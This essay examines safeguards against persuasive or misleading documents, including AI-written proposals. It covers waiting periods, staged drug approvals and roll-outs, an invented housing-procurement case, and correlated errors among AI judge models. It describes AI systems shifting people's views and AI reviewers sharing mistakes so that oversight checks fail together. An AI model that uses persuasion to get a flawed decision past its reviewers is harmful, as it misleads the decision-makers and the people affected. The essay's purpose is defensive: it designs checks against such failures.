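The best evidence that a compulsory wait can change behaviour comes from American gun laws. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 to compare how gun deaths changed in states that introduced a wait, typically of two to seven days, with how they changed elsewhere. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or roughly 36 fewer a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so people do not seem to have switched weapons.

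A state that chooses to introduce a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues separately analyzed the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not adopted one themselves. They again estimated a 17% reduction in gun homicides. The result for gun suicides is less certain, because the estimated reduction of 7% to 11% did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

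Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 12% and that longer waits reduce them more. Some of their other figures are hard to believe. They report a fall of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people overall but 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who make up most of the population. After states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other means rose by 12.6%, far more than the 4.5% rise in gun suicides, which easier access to guns can't readily explain. Arnold and Priestley's smaller estimate of about 5% may be safer. According to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, they found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which suggests that a delay works less well when people can easily drive to a state without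 one.

Luca and colleagues think waiting periods work mainly because anger and suicidal impulses pass. The buyer doesn't have to recognize these states or decide to reconsider.

Bargaining experiments show a similar but less consistent effect. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down low offers in annoyance. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made players wait about ten minutes before answering, and the share of low offers accepted rose from under 20% to between 60% and 80%. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, found that a 24-hour wait reduced refusals when players were dividing lottery tickets, but not when they were dividing cash.

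In these games, the player who made the stingy offer gained from the delay. Calmer people are not necessarily better protected, because irritation is sometimes a useful response to being treated badly.

None of this shows that waiting helps against a persuasive document. An angry man who wants a gun may no longer want it once he has calmed down. But a manager who has read that a supplier passed all three of its tests isn't acting on emotion, and will probably still believe the supplier is good a few days later.

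### How long persuasion by AI lasts

Three studies of conversations with language models followed up with participants a month or more later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on attitudes to British political issues remained after a month.

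In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same year, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations of about eight minutes before the 2024 US election. More than a month later, about 34% of the immediate shift in participants' preferences remained. About 16% of participants did not come back for the follow-up, and if all of them had returned to their original views, the figure would be 25%.

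Comparing the two groups directly at follow-up gave a similar share, 26%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues argue that the direct comparison has too little power to detect a faded effect in a smaller sample. Their simulations support this, but the result remains uncertain. At follow-up, the groups still differed by about three percentage points in how many people said they would vote for Harris, and hardly at all in how many said they would vote for Trump.

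In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. People described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and the model argued against it with evidence aimed at those reasons.

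| Study | What the AI argued about | Share of the effect left | Time since the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | 36% to 42% | One month |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | 34%, or 25% on cautious assumptions | Over a month |
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | About 100% | Two months |

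The difference may come from what people heard afterwards. Voters in an election campaign hear the other side's arguments every day, while somebody who has dropped a conspiracy theory may hear nothing more about it. The claims made by Costello's model were also mostly true, and true claims are more likely to hold up when people check them later. A business document probably resembles the conspiracy case in one respect, since few people will later hear arguments against a particular supplier unless somebody arranges it.

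These studies did not measure how much persuasion fades over a few days. If it faded by the same percentage each day and 36% was left after 30 days, about 90% would be left after three days, and it would take more than two months to fall to 10%. People often forget fastest at the start, so the true figure after three days could be well below 90%, but a wait that short is still unlikely to undo much of the persuasion.

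### When the warning fades first

Waiting can make a misleading document more persuasive. In a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, students read articles on subjects such as whether nuclear-powered submarines were feasible. Some read articles attributed to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same articles attributed to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, far more students changed their opinions when the source was trusted. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, partly because agreement with the distrusted sources had grown.

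Psychologists call this growth the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the argument longer than their reason to doubt it. Suppose a report raises a reader's support for a project by 10 points, and a warning that the contractor wrote it takes away 8 of them. If 40% of the report's effect is left after a month but only 10% of the warning's, the net gain in support will have grown from 2 points to 3.2.

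The effect appears only under certain conditions, and for a time researchers doubted that it existed. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) could produce it reliably when people studied the arguments closely and learned only afterwards that the source was unreliable, but not when the warning came before the message. A committee that gets its papers first and the conflict-of-interest note later is therefore at greater risk. The note should go at the top of the document, much as American intelligence agencies now attach fabrication notices to the reports themselves, and staff should show it again when the waiting period ends.

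### What should happen during the wait

If no new evidence arrives during the wait, the decision-maker comes back to the same document with much the same belief. So the organisation should say beforehand what evidence has to arrive, such as test results, customer references or a written rebuttal, and the approval should lapse if that evidence doesn't arrive.

Somebody else should then decide whether to renew the decision, using the criteria set at the start. Suppose a persuasive report leads a manager to approve a bad product 60% of the time. If the same manager rereads the report a week later and stands by 90% of those approvals, the bad product still gets through 54% of the time. Now suppose a colleague who has not seen the report must decide whether to renew each approval, and does so only if the product passes at least eight of ten fresh laboratory tests. A bad product passes that check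 about 5.5% of the time, so its overall chance of approval falls to about 3%. Nearly all the improvement comes from the tests, which the laboratory has time to run during the week's wait.

The document's author, whether a person or an AI system, should have no contact with either of them meanwhile, because the author could explain away awkward evidence, as Wirecard's head of accounting did. Honest authors sometimes find mistakes or have useful answers, so authors should be able to send written corrections to a third person, who passes on the facts and supporting evidence but leaves out the advocacy.

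This is hard to arrange in a small organisation, where the author, the manager and the colleague may share an office. Sending the renewal to an outside accountant or a board member would help, at least for the largest decisions.

### Holding back payments

Banks in the United Kingdom must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has tricked the customer into paying. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

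This rule depends on suspicion, so a fraud that looks normal will go through. The bank may still notice signs the customer can't see, such as complaints about the receiving account, and it can process the vast majority of payments without delay. A company that delays every large payment to a new account doesn't need to suspect anything, but it holds up many honest payments to catch a few fraudulent ones.

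Either kind of hold also helps only if someone uses the time to check the decision. The employee at Arup took about a week to discover the deepfake fraud, so a three-day hold without a call-back would probably have expired before then.

### The price of delay and the lure of the waiver

Delaying planned payments can cost almost nothing. If a company makes 1,000 payments a year of €100,000 each and every payment arrives three days late, its suppliers lose a total of about €41,000 in interest, assuming a rate of 5%. They lose nothing if staff start the wait three days before the invoice is due.

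People resent a delay much more when they are impatient for the thing itself. A 1974 law made American home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving certain disclosures and completing the purchase. Sovern describes how angry buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game, chanting "down with RESPA", the law's initials. Congress later amended the law, and by 2014 the final disclosures had to be available only one business day before completion. A long compulsory wait for every decision is unlikely to survive, so it makes sense to limit such waits to decisions that are large and hard to reverse.

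A delay also gives the author a reason to invent a deadline. Doorstep sellers would say they couldn't offer the discount if they had to come back. Some contractors in Sovern's survey told customers they could give up the right to cancel and have the work start immediately, which may have been illegal.

Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and 90% of fraudulent requests are marked urgent, compared with 5% of honest ones. If staff waive the waiting period for every request marked urgent, 90% of fraudulent requests will avoid it, but only 5% of honest ones will benefit. A request marked urgent is also about 18 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average request. The urgency should therefore be confirmed using information from outside the request, and someone other than the person under pressure should decide whether to waive the wait.

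Sometimes the manipulator wants the delay. For example, a manufacturer whose product is injuring people gains from every week that a regulator spends reconsidering a recall. In that case, the regulator should suspend sales before the waiting period starts, because sales can resume if the product turns out to be safe.

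## Provisional drug approval and other decisions taken in stages

A waiting period delays good decisions as much as bad ones. An organisation can often avoid this delay by first acting temporarily or on a small scale, and stopping if the results are poor. This limits the damage that a misleading document can do, even if nobody finds out that it was misleading.

A decision is reversible only if someone has evidence that it is going wrong, the power to end it and an incentive to do so. American regulators have approved some drugs provisionally since 1992, and at least one of these conditions has often been missing.

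### How accelerated approval works

Through accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or better. The company must show that the drug affects an early sign, such as tumour size, in a way that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. It must then normally run a confirmatory trial to check the benefit itself. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

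Provisional approval can get a good drug to patients years earlier, as with pembrolizumab for melanoma, but the early evidence is often limited. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 cancer approvals that the FDA had since converted to regular approval or withdrawn. About half of the main trials behind them had 130 patients or fewer, and 90 had no comparison group.

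### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a 2003 trial, 36.3% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Trials stopped for this reason tend to overstate the benefit, since a lucky run of results can lead researchers to stop.

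The FDA approved Makena in 2011. FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* explains that the agency took fewer early births as a sign that the babies would probably be healthier, and that no other drug was approved to reduce them. The confirmatory trial, nearly four times larger than the first, found neither fewer early births nor healthier babies. Differences between the women in the two trials did not explain the conflicting results.

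The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the FDA announced its final decision in April 2023. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, puts the gap between proposal and decision at two and a half years. Makena stayed approved throughout that time, and doctors could use up their remaining stock afterwards.

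Nine of the twelve years had passed before the FDA proposed withdrawal, so the hearing explains only part of the delay. For most of those nine years, there was no decisive result. Approval can slow a confirmatory trial, because a patient whose doctor can prescribe the drug has little reason to join a study that might give her a placebo. The company also had little reason to hurry, since it could sell Makena while the question stayed open.

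### How often confirmatory trials are late or negative

In *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) looked at 177 trials that the FDA had required for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021. Companies typically had three and a half years to finish a trial. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late, including 15 of the 16 for diseases other than cancer. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify the reasons for the delays.

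Delay may be a bad sign, because a company that expects good results has an incentive to get them quickly. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, drugs took a median of 3.1 years to convert to regular approval and 3.8 years to be withdrawn, though part of that gap may be the time it takes to withdraw a drug after its trial has failed.

Tibau and colleagues also followed all 167 provisional cancer approvals granted from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to regular approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still provisional. Of the 31 withdrawals, only 12 were for lack of benefit, nine were because nobody had produced the confirmatory data, and ten involved concerns about safety or effectiveness.

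These figures make the drugs look better than they are, because conversion does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study, co-written by Ian T. T. Liu, of 46 cancer approvals at least five years old. The FDA had converted 63% of them, but only 43% had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life. At least a fifth therefore gained regular approval without showing either, partly because some confirmatory trials measure another early sign. A further 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

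### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA must set the conditions for the trial by the day of approval, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must now report progress every six months.

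The law also sets out a faster way to withdraw a drug. The company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. If the commissioner does not hear the appeal, it goes to someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal.

Starting the confirmatory trial early may matter most. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not, though the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that ten of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had trials at least under way. This is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because the share in Tibau and colleagues' sample was already 75%. If the share were still 75%, ten or more out of 11 would happen about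 20% of the time.

Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, examined 161 US cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group. In August 2025, 67 of them were still awaiting confirmation. The confirmatory trials were not necessarily late, since companies typically get several years to finish them. But the law has no automatic expiry, so a provisional approval lasts until the company gives it up or the FDA acts.

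### When the evidence is clear enough to act on

The FDA approved Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. About six months later, the drug failed in a trial that combined it with another medicine. Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer* reports that in 2022 the FDA nevertheless rejected a petition to withdraw it. The agency noted that the trial had used a lower dose than the approved one, and that patients with this cancer needed more treatments.

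Both points were reasonable, but a company can nearly always find some difference between a failed trial and ordinary use. The FDA could have avoided much of the argument by stating at approval which trial, at which dose, would settle the question.

A trial of 724 people then tested Zepzelca at the approved dose. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The manufacturer, Jazz, announced the result in June 2026 and soon agreed to give up the drug's approval for this use, which the FDA withdrew on 30 September.

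Jazz did this even though 60% to 70% of the drug's US sales came from outside its other approved use. A company may therefore cooperate against its short-term interest when the evidence is clear and the regulator is willing to act. The chance of returning a drug to the market probably helps too. Within days of a failed trial in 2022, GSK announced that it would withdraw its cancer drug Blenrep, then brought it back in 2025 as part of a combination that had succeeded in new trials.

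Doctors can also act before the regulator does. Use of several cancer drugs fell after negative confirmatory results, according to research reported in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025). Publishing results promptly therefore limits harm even when formal withdrawal is slow.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have worked out when it is better to hold back from an irreversible decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) restates the argument using the example of land that an owner can develop now or later but can never restore.

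Suppose a council is considering a road through a wood. Building this year instead of next would bring an extra £1 million in benefits. After that, there is a 60% chance that the road will be worth £5 million more than the wood, and a 40% chance that the wood will be worth £4 million more than the road. By the end of the year, a survey will show which is worth more. The table gives the gain or loss compared with never building, ignoring interest.

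| Choice | Road worth more (60%) | Wood worth more (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £6 million | −£3 million | £2.4 million |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | £5 million | £0 | £3 million |

Waiting is worth £600,000 more than building now, because the council can then keep the wood if it proves more valuable. A simple comparison of expected benefits favours building because it compares the £2.4 million from building with zero, leaving out the value of waiting. In Graham-Tomasi's version of the rule, the council should build now only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to reverse the decision. The immediate gain is £1 million, and the expected loss is 0.4 × £4 million, or £1.6 million.

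Waiting has this value only if the council will learn something. Without the survey, it would face the same odds next year and build anyway, having lost £1 million.

A persuasive author can also manipulate the calculation. If the author convinces the council that the wood has only a 10% chance of being worth more, the expected loss falls to £400,000 and building now looks right. The rule helps people reason about irreversible choices, but it is unsound if its probabilities come from the document's author. A fixed limit on how much the council can commit at once does not depend on those probabilities.

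Graham-Tomasi also considers land that the owner can develop in parts, with each extra part bringing less benefit than the last. The prospect of learning more then justifies developing less of it at first, though not necessarily none.

### How large the first step should be

Suppose an organisation with 1,000 sites is buying a system from a supplier whose report hides a flaw. The flaw harms 5% of the sites that use the system, costing £1,000 per affected site per week. The organisation reviews the results after four weeks. The chance of seeing the harm follows the formula auditors use when they sample claims.

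| Sites in the first step | Expected loss before the review | Chance that any site shows the harm | Expected loss including a later roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2,000 | 40% | About £121,000 |
| 60 | £12,000 | About 95% | About £21,000 |
| 1,000 | £200,000 | Almost 100% | £200,000 |

A smaller first stage limits the loss, but the organisation learns less from it. A ten-site trial costs the least to run but finds nothing 60% of the time. The last column assumes that, when this happens, the organisation extends the system to the other 990 sites and loses another £198,000 on average before the next review. A 60-site trial costs six times as much to run but reduces the expected total by about £100,000.

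These figures assume that the harm appears within four weeks and that the organisation, not the supplier, picks the sites at random.

The actual loss could also exceed the expected loss, reaching £240,000 in a 60-site trial if the flaw affected every site. An organisation that can't afford this needs fewer sites, an earlier review or a way to cap the loss at each site, such as a limit on the payments the system can make.

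Staging costs money when the system works. Suppose a working system saves each site £20 a week and a flawed one saves nothing. Holding back 940 sites for four weeks forgoes about £75,000 in savings if the system works, while the 60-site trial saves about £179,000 if it is flawed. Staging pays on average only if the chance of a flaw is above about 30%. If the harm would show within one week, reviewing the trial then would cut the cost of delay by three quarters.

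### Releasing software to a few users first

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users before giving it to everyone else. If a company has a million users and chooses 1% of them at random, 10,000 people get the new version. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will almost certainly show up, and it will harm about ten people instead of 1,000. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that group.

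The old version crashes sometimes too, so the company has to compare the two. If 2% of users normally have a crash on a given day, about 200 of the 10,000 will have one even if the new version is no worse, and random variation will usually leave the number between 170 and 230. The company can program its systems to restore the old version when the number passes 250, so that the developers have no opportunity to explain the crashes away.

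Here the company has the evidence and the power to reverse the release, and it may lose customers if it doesn't. That incentive disappears when the harm is profitable. If a redesigned checkout page tricks people into buying insurance, the company's figures will show higher sales, so someone outside the sales team should decide what counts as harm.

Switching back can also be harder than expected. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

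### Rules for a staged decision

An organisation that wants to limit its losses whatever a document's author writes can follow five rules:

1. Cap each step at a worst-case loss that the organisation can bear, and check that the step is large enough to reveal the harm.
2. Fix the measure of harm before the step begins, as scientists do in a registered report.
3. Let permission expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.
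4. Test the way back before relying on it, for example by returning one site to the old system.
5. Limit the total that all the steps together can put at risk.

An expiry date changes who benefits from delay. Makena's manufacturer could keep selling the drug while the FDA built its case and held a hearing. If the approval had expired by default, the manufacturer would have had to produce good evidence to stay on the market.

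Strict automatic expiry would also penalise good products. Of the 54 late trials that Deshmukh and colleagues counted, 27 later met the FDA's requirement or were released from it, typically a year after the deadline. Automatic expiry could have taken useful drugs away from patients for that year. A regulator could instead allow one short renewal if the trial has enrolled an agreed number of patients, and let people who are already benefiting stay on the drug. Someone other than the original decision-maker should decide on the renewal, as after a waiting period.

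### Small approvals that add up

Authors can get around a cap by splitting a large request into small ones. Suppose 20 managers each approve a ten-site trial of the flawed system. Each trial has an expected loss of £2,000, but together they cover 200 sites and have an expected loss of £40,000. Only about eight managers will see any harm, mostly at a single site, and each may dismiss it as a local problem.

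A shared register solves both problems if it counts sites and harm across all trials. It should group requests by supplier and purpose, because an author can easily give each request a different title.

If each new version of a service is allowed to be up to 3% slower than the last, 20 successive versions that are each 2% slower will all pass, and the service will end up about a third slower than the original. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the one before.

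Public spending on provisional drugs has accumulated in a similar way, with the FDA approving each application separately. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimates that two public insurance programmes spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials.

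### Late harm, dependence and decisions that cannot be staged

A review after four weeks cannot find harm that takes a year to appear. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, although some of its experts objected that the safety data were limited. The agency required a further safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the study had enrolled only 21 by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

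If a drug seriously harms one patient in 100, a study of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case, while a study of 21 has a 19% chance. An organisation that suspects a product may cause delayed harm should keep the number of users small until enough of them have used it for long enough. It also needs to keep following the first users after it lets more people use the product, since slow harms will appear in them first.

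By then, people may have come to depend on the product. An expert quoted by AJMC (2025) called taking patients off a drug a "huge disruption". The lack of an alternative makes this worse, and it was one of the FDA's reasons for leaving Zepzelca on sale in 2022. In an office, staff may forget how to do a task without the new software, or the supplier of the old system may discontinue it. Keeping the old system running at some sites costs money, but it preserves the skills and a comparison group.

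Some decisions cannot usefully be tried on a small scale. A hospital cannot remove half a kidney to test a diagnosis, and a company that publishes a secret formula cannot make its competitors forget it. Splitting a project into phases may not help, because a half-built bridge carries no traffic and people use the money already spent to argue for finishing it.

In these cases, the decision-maker can still investigate in stages. The hospital can order a scan, then a biopsy from a laboratory that had no part in the first diagnosis, and operate only if both support it. The operation requires stronger evidence than a treatment the patient could stop.

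## One purchasing decision taken through the combined procedure

An organisation needs several safeguards for a large decision because each one misses some problems. A small first stage limits losses but cannot reveal an option that the proposal left out, and phoning a referee will not uncover a harm that nobody has measured. This invented example applies seven safeguards to one purchase.

A city receives 6,000 applications for public housing a year, and its caseworkers mark about 600 as urgent. A supplier offers a system that ranks the applications automatically, for €400,000 a year over five years. The supplier used AI to write the proposal, the supporting studies and the summary for councillors. The documents are clear and consistent, but they have five faults that the councillors can't see.

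| What the documents say | What is true |
|---|---|
| The city must buy the system or accept a growing backlog | Two more caseworkers would clear the backlog for less |
| All three pilots succeeded | The supplier ran eight pilots |
| One pilot city cut its average wait from 14 months to nine | It hired six caseworkers in the same year |
| The system finds 95% of urgent cases | The study left out applications with a missing document, and the system finds only 70% of the urgent ones among these |
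| Reliable rent records support each ranking | The records mix up tenants who share a name |

### From the criteria to the first stage

Before inviting proposals, the council's housing committee decides that a system must find at least 90% of the urgent cases in a random sample of the city's own past applications. The supplier therefore can't win the contract by citing its three good pilots. But its system will pass this test with 95%, because the archived files include any missing documents that applicants sent in before their cases closed.

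Two housing officers who haven't read the proposal then separately write a page each on what causes the backlog and how they would reduce it. Both suggest hiring staff, so the councillors learn of an option that the proposal omits. The officers know nothing about the pilots, so this step can't expose false claims about the pilots.

A clerk with no vote copies the facts from the proposal into a template the city designed. The template has no place for the phrase "proven and fair". The field for the number of pilots run stays blank, because the proposal describes three without saying whether there were others. But the misleading story about shorter waits fits in the results field.

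Next, an officer phones the three pilot cities, using numbers from their own websites. One explains that it hired six caseworkers, and another mentions a fourth city that dropped out. The officer also asks what share of urgent cases the system finds. All three cities say 95%, but they read the figure from the supplier's dashboard, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

The city pays a tenants' advice centre to look for errors and gives it the full studies. The centre learns from an appendix that the researchers left out applications with missing documents. It can't tell how well the system handles such applications, because the studies contain no figures for them. It also misses the fault in the rent records, which no document mentions.

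The supplier now offers a discount that ends on Friday. The committee's rules require a four-week pause whatever the offer, and the city uses the time to run its test on old applications. The pause prevents the deadline from rushing the decision, but waiting alone would not correct any of the five faults.

In the first stage, which lasts three months, the system ranks every new application, but the caseworkers' own ranking still decides who gets a home. This stage can safely cover the whole city because the system's mistakes can't prevent anyone from getting a home.

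Because of what the advice centre found, the committee has staff count results separately for applications with missing documents. The system finds 95% of urgent cases when the documents are complete and 70% when one is missing. About 15% of urgent applicants lack a document, so the system finds about 91% of urgent cases overall (0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 70%). It would pass a single 90% threshold, even though it would overlook about 27 urgent households with missing documents every year.

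The committee expects about 22 such households during the trial and decides in advance to reject the system if it misses four or more. A system that misses 30% of them will fail this test about 93% of the time, and one that misses 5% will fail about 2% of the time. The supplier's system misses seven, so the city hires two caseworkers instead.

The fault in the rent records goes undetected through all seven steps. The caseworkers use the same records as the system, so both make the same mistakes and comparing their results doesn't reveal the fault.

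### Why the safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

If four checks each miss 20% of faults and fail independently, the probability that a fault gets past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If there is also a 10% chance that one shared cause disables all four, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016, or about 10%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it to about 5%, but adding four more checks with the same weakness would leave it at about 10%.

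Engineers call this common-cause failure. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, defines it as several components failing from a shared root cause. Most nuclear safety assessments of the time had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. For a first rough estimate, the guide suggests assuming that a tenth of each component's failures are shared. On that milder assumption, the four checks would still miss about 2.1% of faults, 13 times as many as if they were independent.

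AI reviewers share many of their failures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided as much information as two independent judges, while panels of people were roughly twice as independent. Some of the errors may be defensible readings, since answers were scored against whatever most of 100 human annotators chose.

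Buying models from different companies doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding five weaker models to six strong ones roughly doubled the independent information, but a vote among the three models above was still more accurate.

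Three shared causes are especially likely in the city's case.

| Shared cause | What it weakens | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model drafts the proposal, fills in the template and writes the rebuttal | Template and rebuttal | A person fills in the decisive fields, and people or a different model write the rebuttal | Different models share many mistakes |
| One company supplies the rent records | The test on old applications and the three-month trial | Staff check 59 random records with landlords | Errors in fewer than 5% of records may escape |
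| One tired committee takes every decision | Every step that needs judgment | Different people set the criteria and decide on renewal | A small city may not have enough people |

To find such causes, the city can list the model, the data and the people behind each check, and look for entries that appear more than once. The IAEA recommends a similar search for components with the same design, manufacturer, location or maintenance procedures. It also warns that components of different types may contain identical parts. Similarly, a caseworker and a computer seem like very different checks even when both rely on the same rent records.

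### Manipulating the procedure itself

An author who can't get a bad proposal through the procedure may try to change the procedure. The criteria can also become skewed without anyone intending it, if a busy official asks a biased language model to draft them. A draft with a single 90% threshold would look rigorous, but the flawed system would meet that threshold.

Staff can test draft criteria by inventing a bad system and checking that the criteria reject it. For example, a system that overlooks a third of applicants with missing documents would still find about 91% of urgent cases, so the criteria would need a separate threshold for applicants with missing documents. This test reveals only weaknesses that somebody thinks of, so the city should have applicants' advisers invent some of the bad systems.

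The list of options should always include changing nothing, spending the same money on staff, and any options from the officers' first judgments. Nobody should be able to remove an option without giving a written reason. Even so, the list will not include a good option that nobody in the city has heard of.

Someone who sets the agenda can pick the winner without saying anything false. Suppose three councillors rank the options like this:

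| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ranking system | More caseworkers | Simpler form |
| B | More caseworkers | Simpler form | Ranking system |
| C | Simpler form | Ranking system | More caseworkers |

If the councillors first vote between caseworkers and the form, caseworkers win and then lose to the ranking system. If they first vote between the system and the form, the form wins and then loses to caseworkers. An official who knows the councillors' views can work out which order favours the system, or ask a language model to do it. The committee can prevent this by ranking all the options at once and drawing lots if the majority preferences form a cycle like this one. This stops anybody from steering the result, but it doesn't identify the best option.

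An author can cite an emergency as a reason to skip the procedure altogether. AI can quickly write a moving and accurate account of families facing a cold winter, which shows that the city must act but not that it must sign a five-year contract. An emergency exception should therefore allow only temporary measures, such as hiring agency caseworkers for six weeks. Someone outside the housing department should also confirm the emergency from the shelters' figures. This defence fails when only a permanent measure would help, and the city must then accept a higher risk of error.

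### When more reviewers check less

Adding a reviewer can make the others less careful. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: a shared fault can defeat all the guards, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of the three reasons.

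*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent check. For 92.5% of them, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Where the rules required double-checking, it made no significant difference to errors. There were too few independent checks for the researchers to tell how well they work.

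In interviews and observations for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses blamed a lack of time and staff, and some thought the second check was pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of such research, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

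Experiments support keeping the first result hidden. In two experiments reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, alone or in pairs. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors had. When the marks were hidden, Cymek found no sign that people in pairs made less effort than people working alone. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so even a weakened second check was better than none. Cymek also describes an earlier study in which people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed it.

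Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all doing the same job and running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it was impossible to do both.

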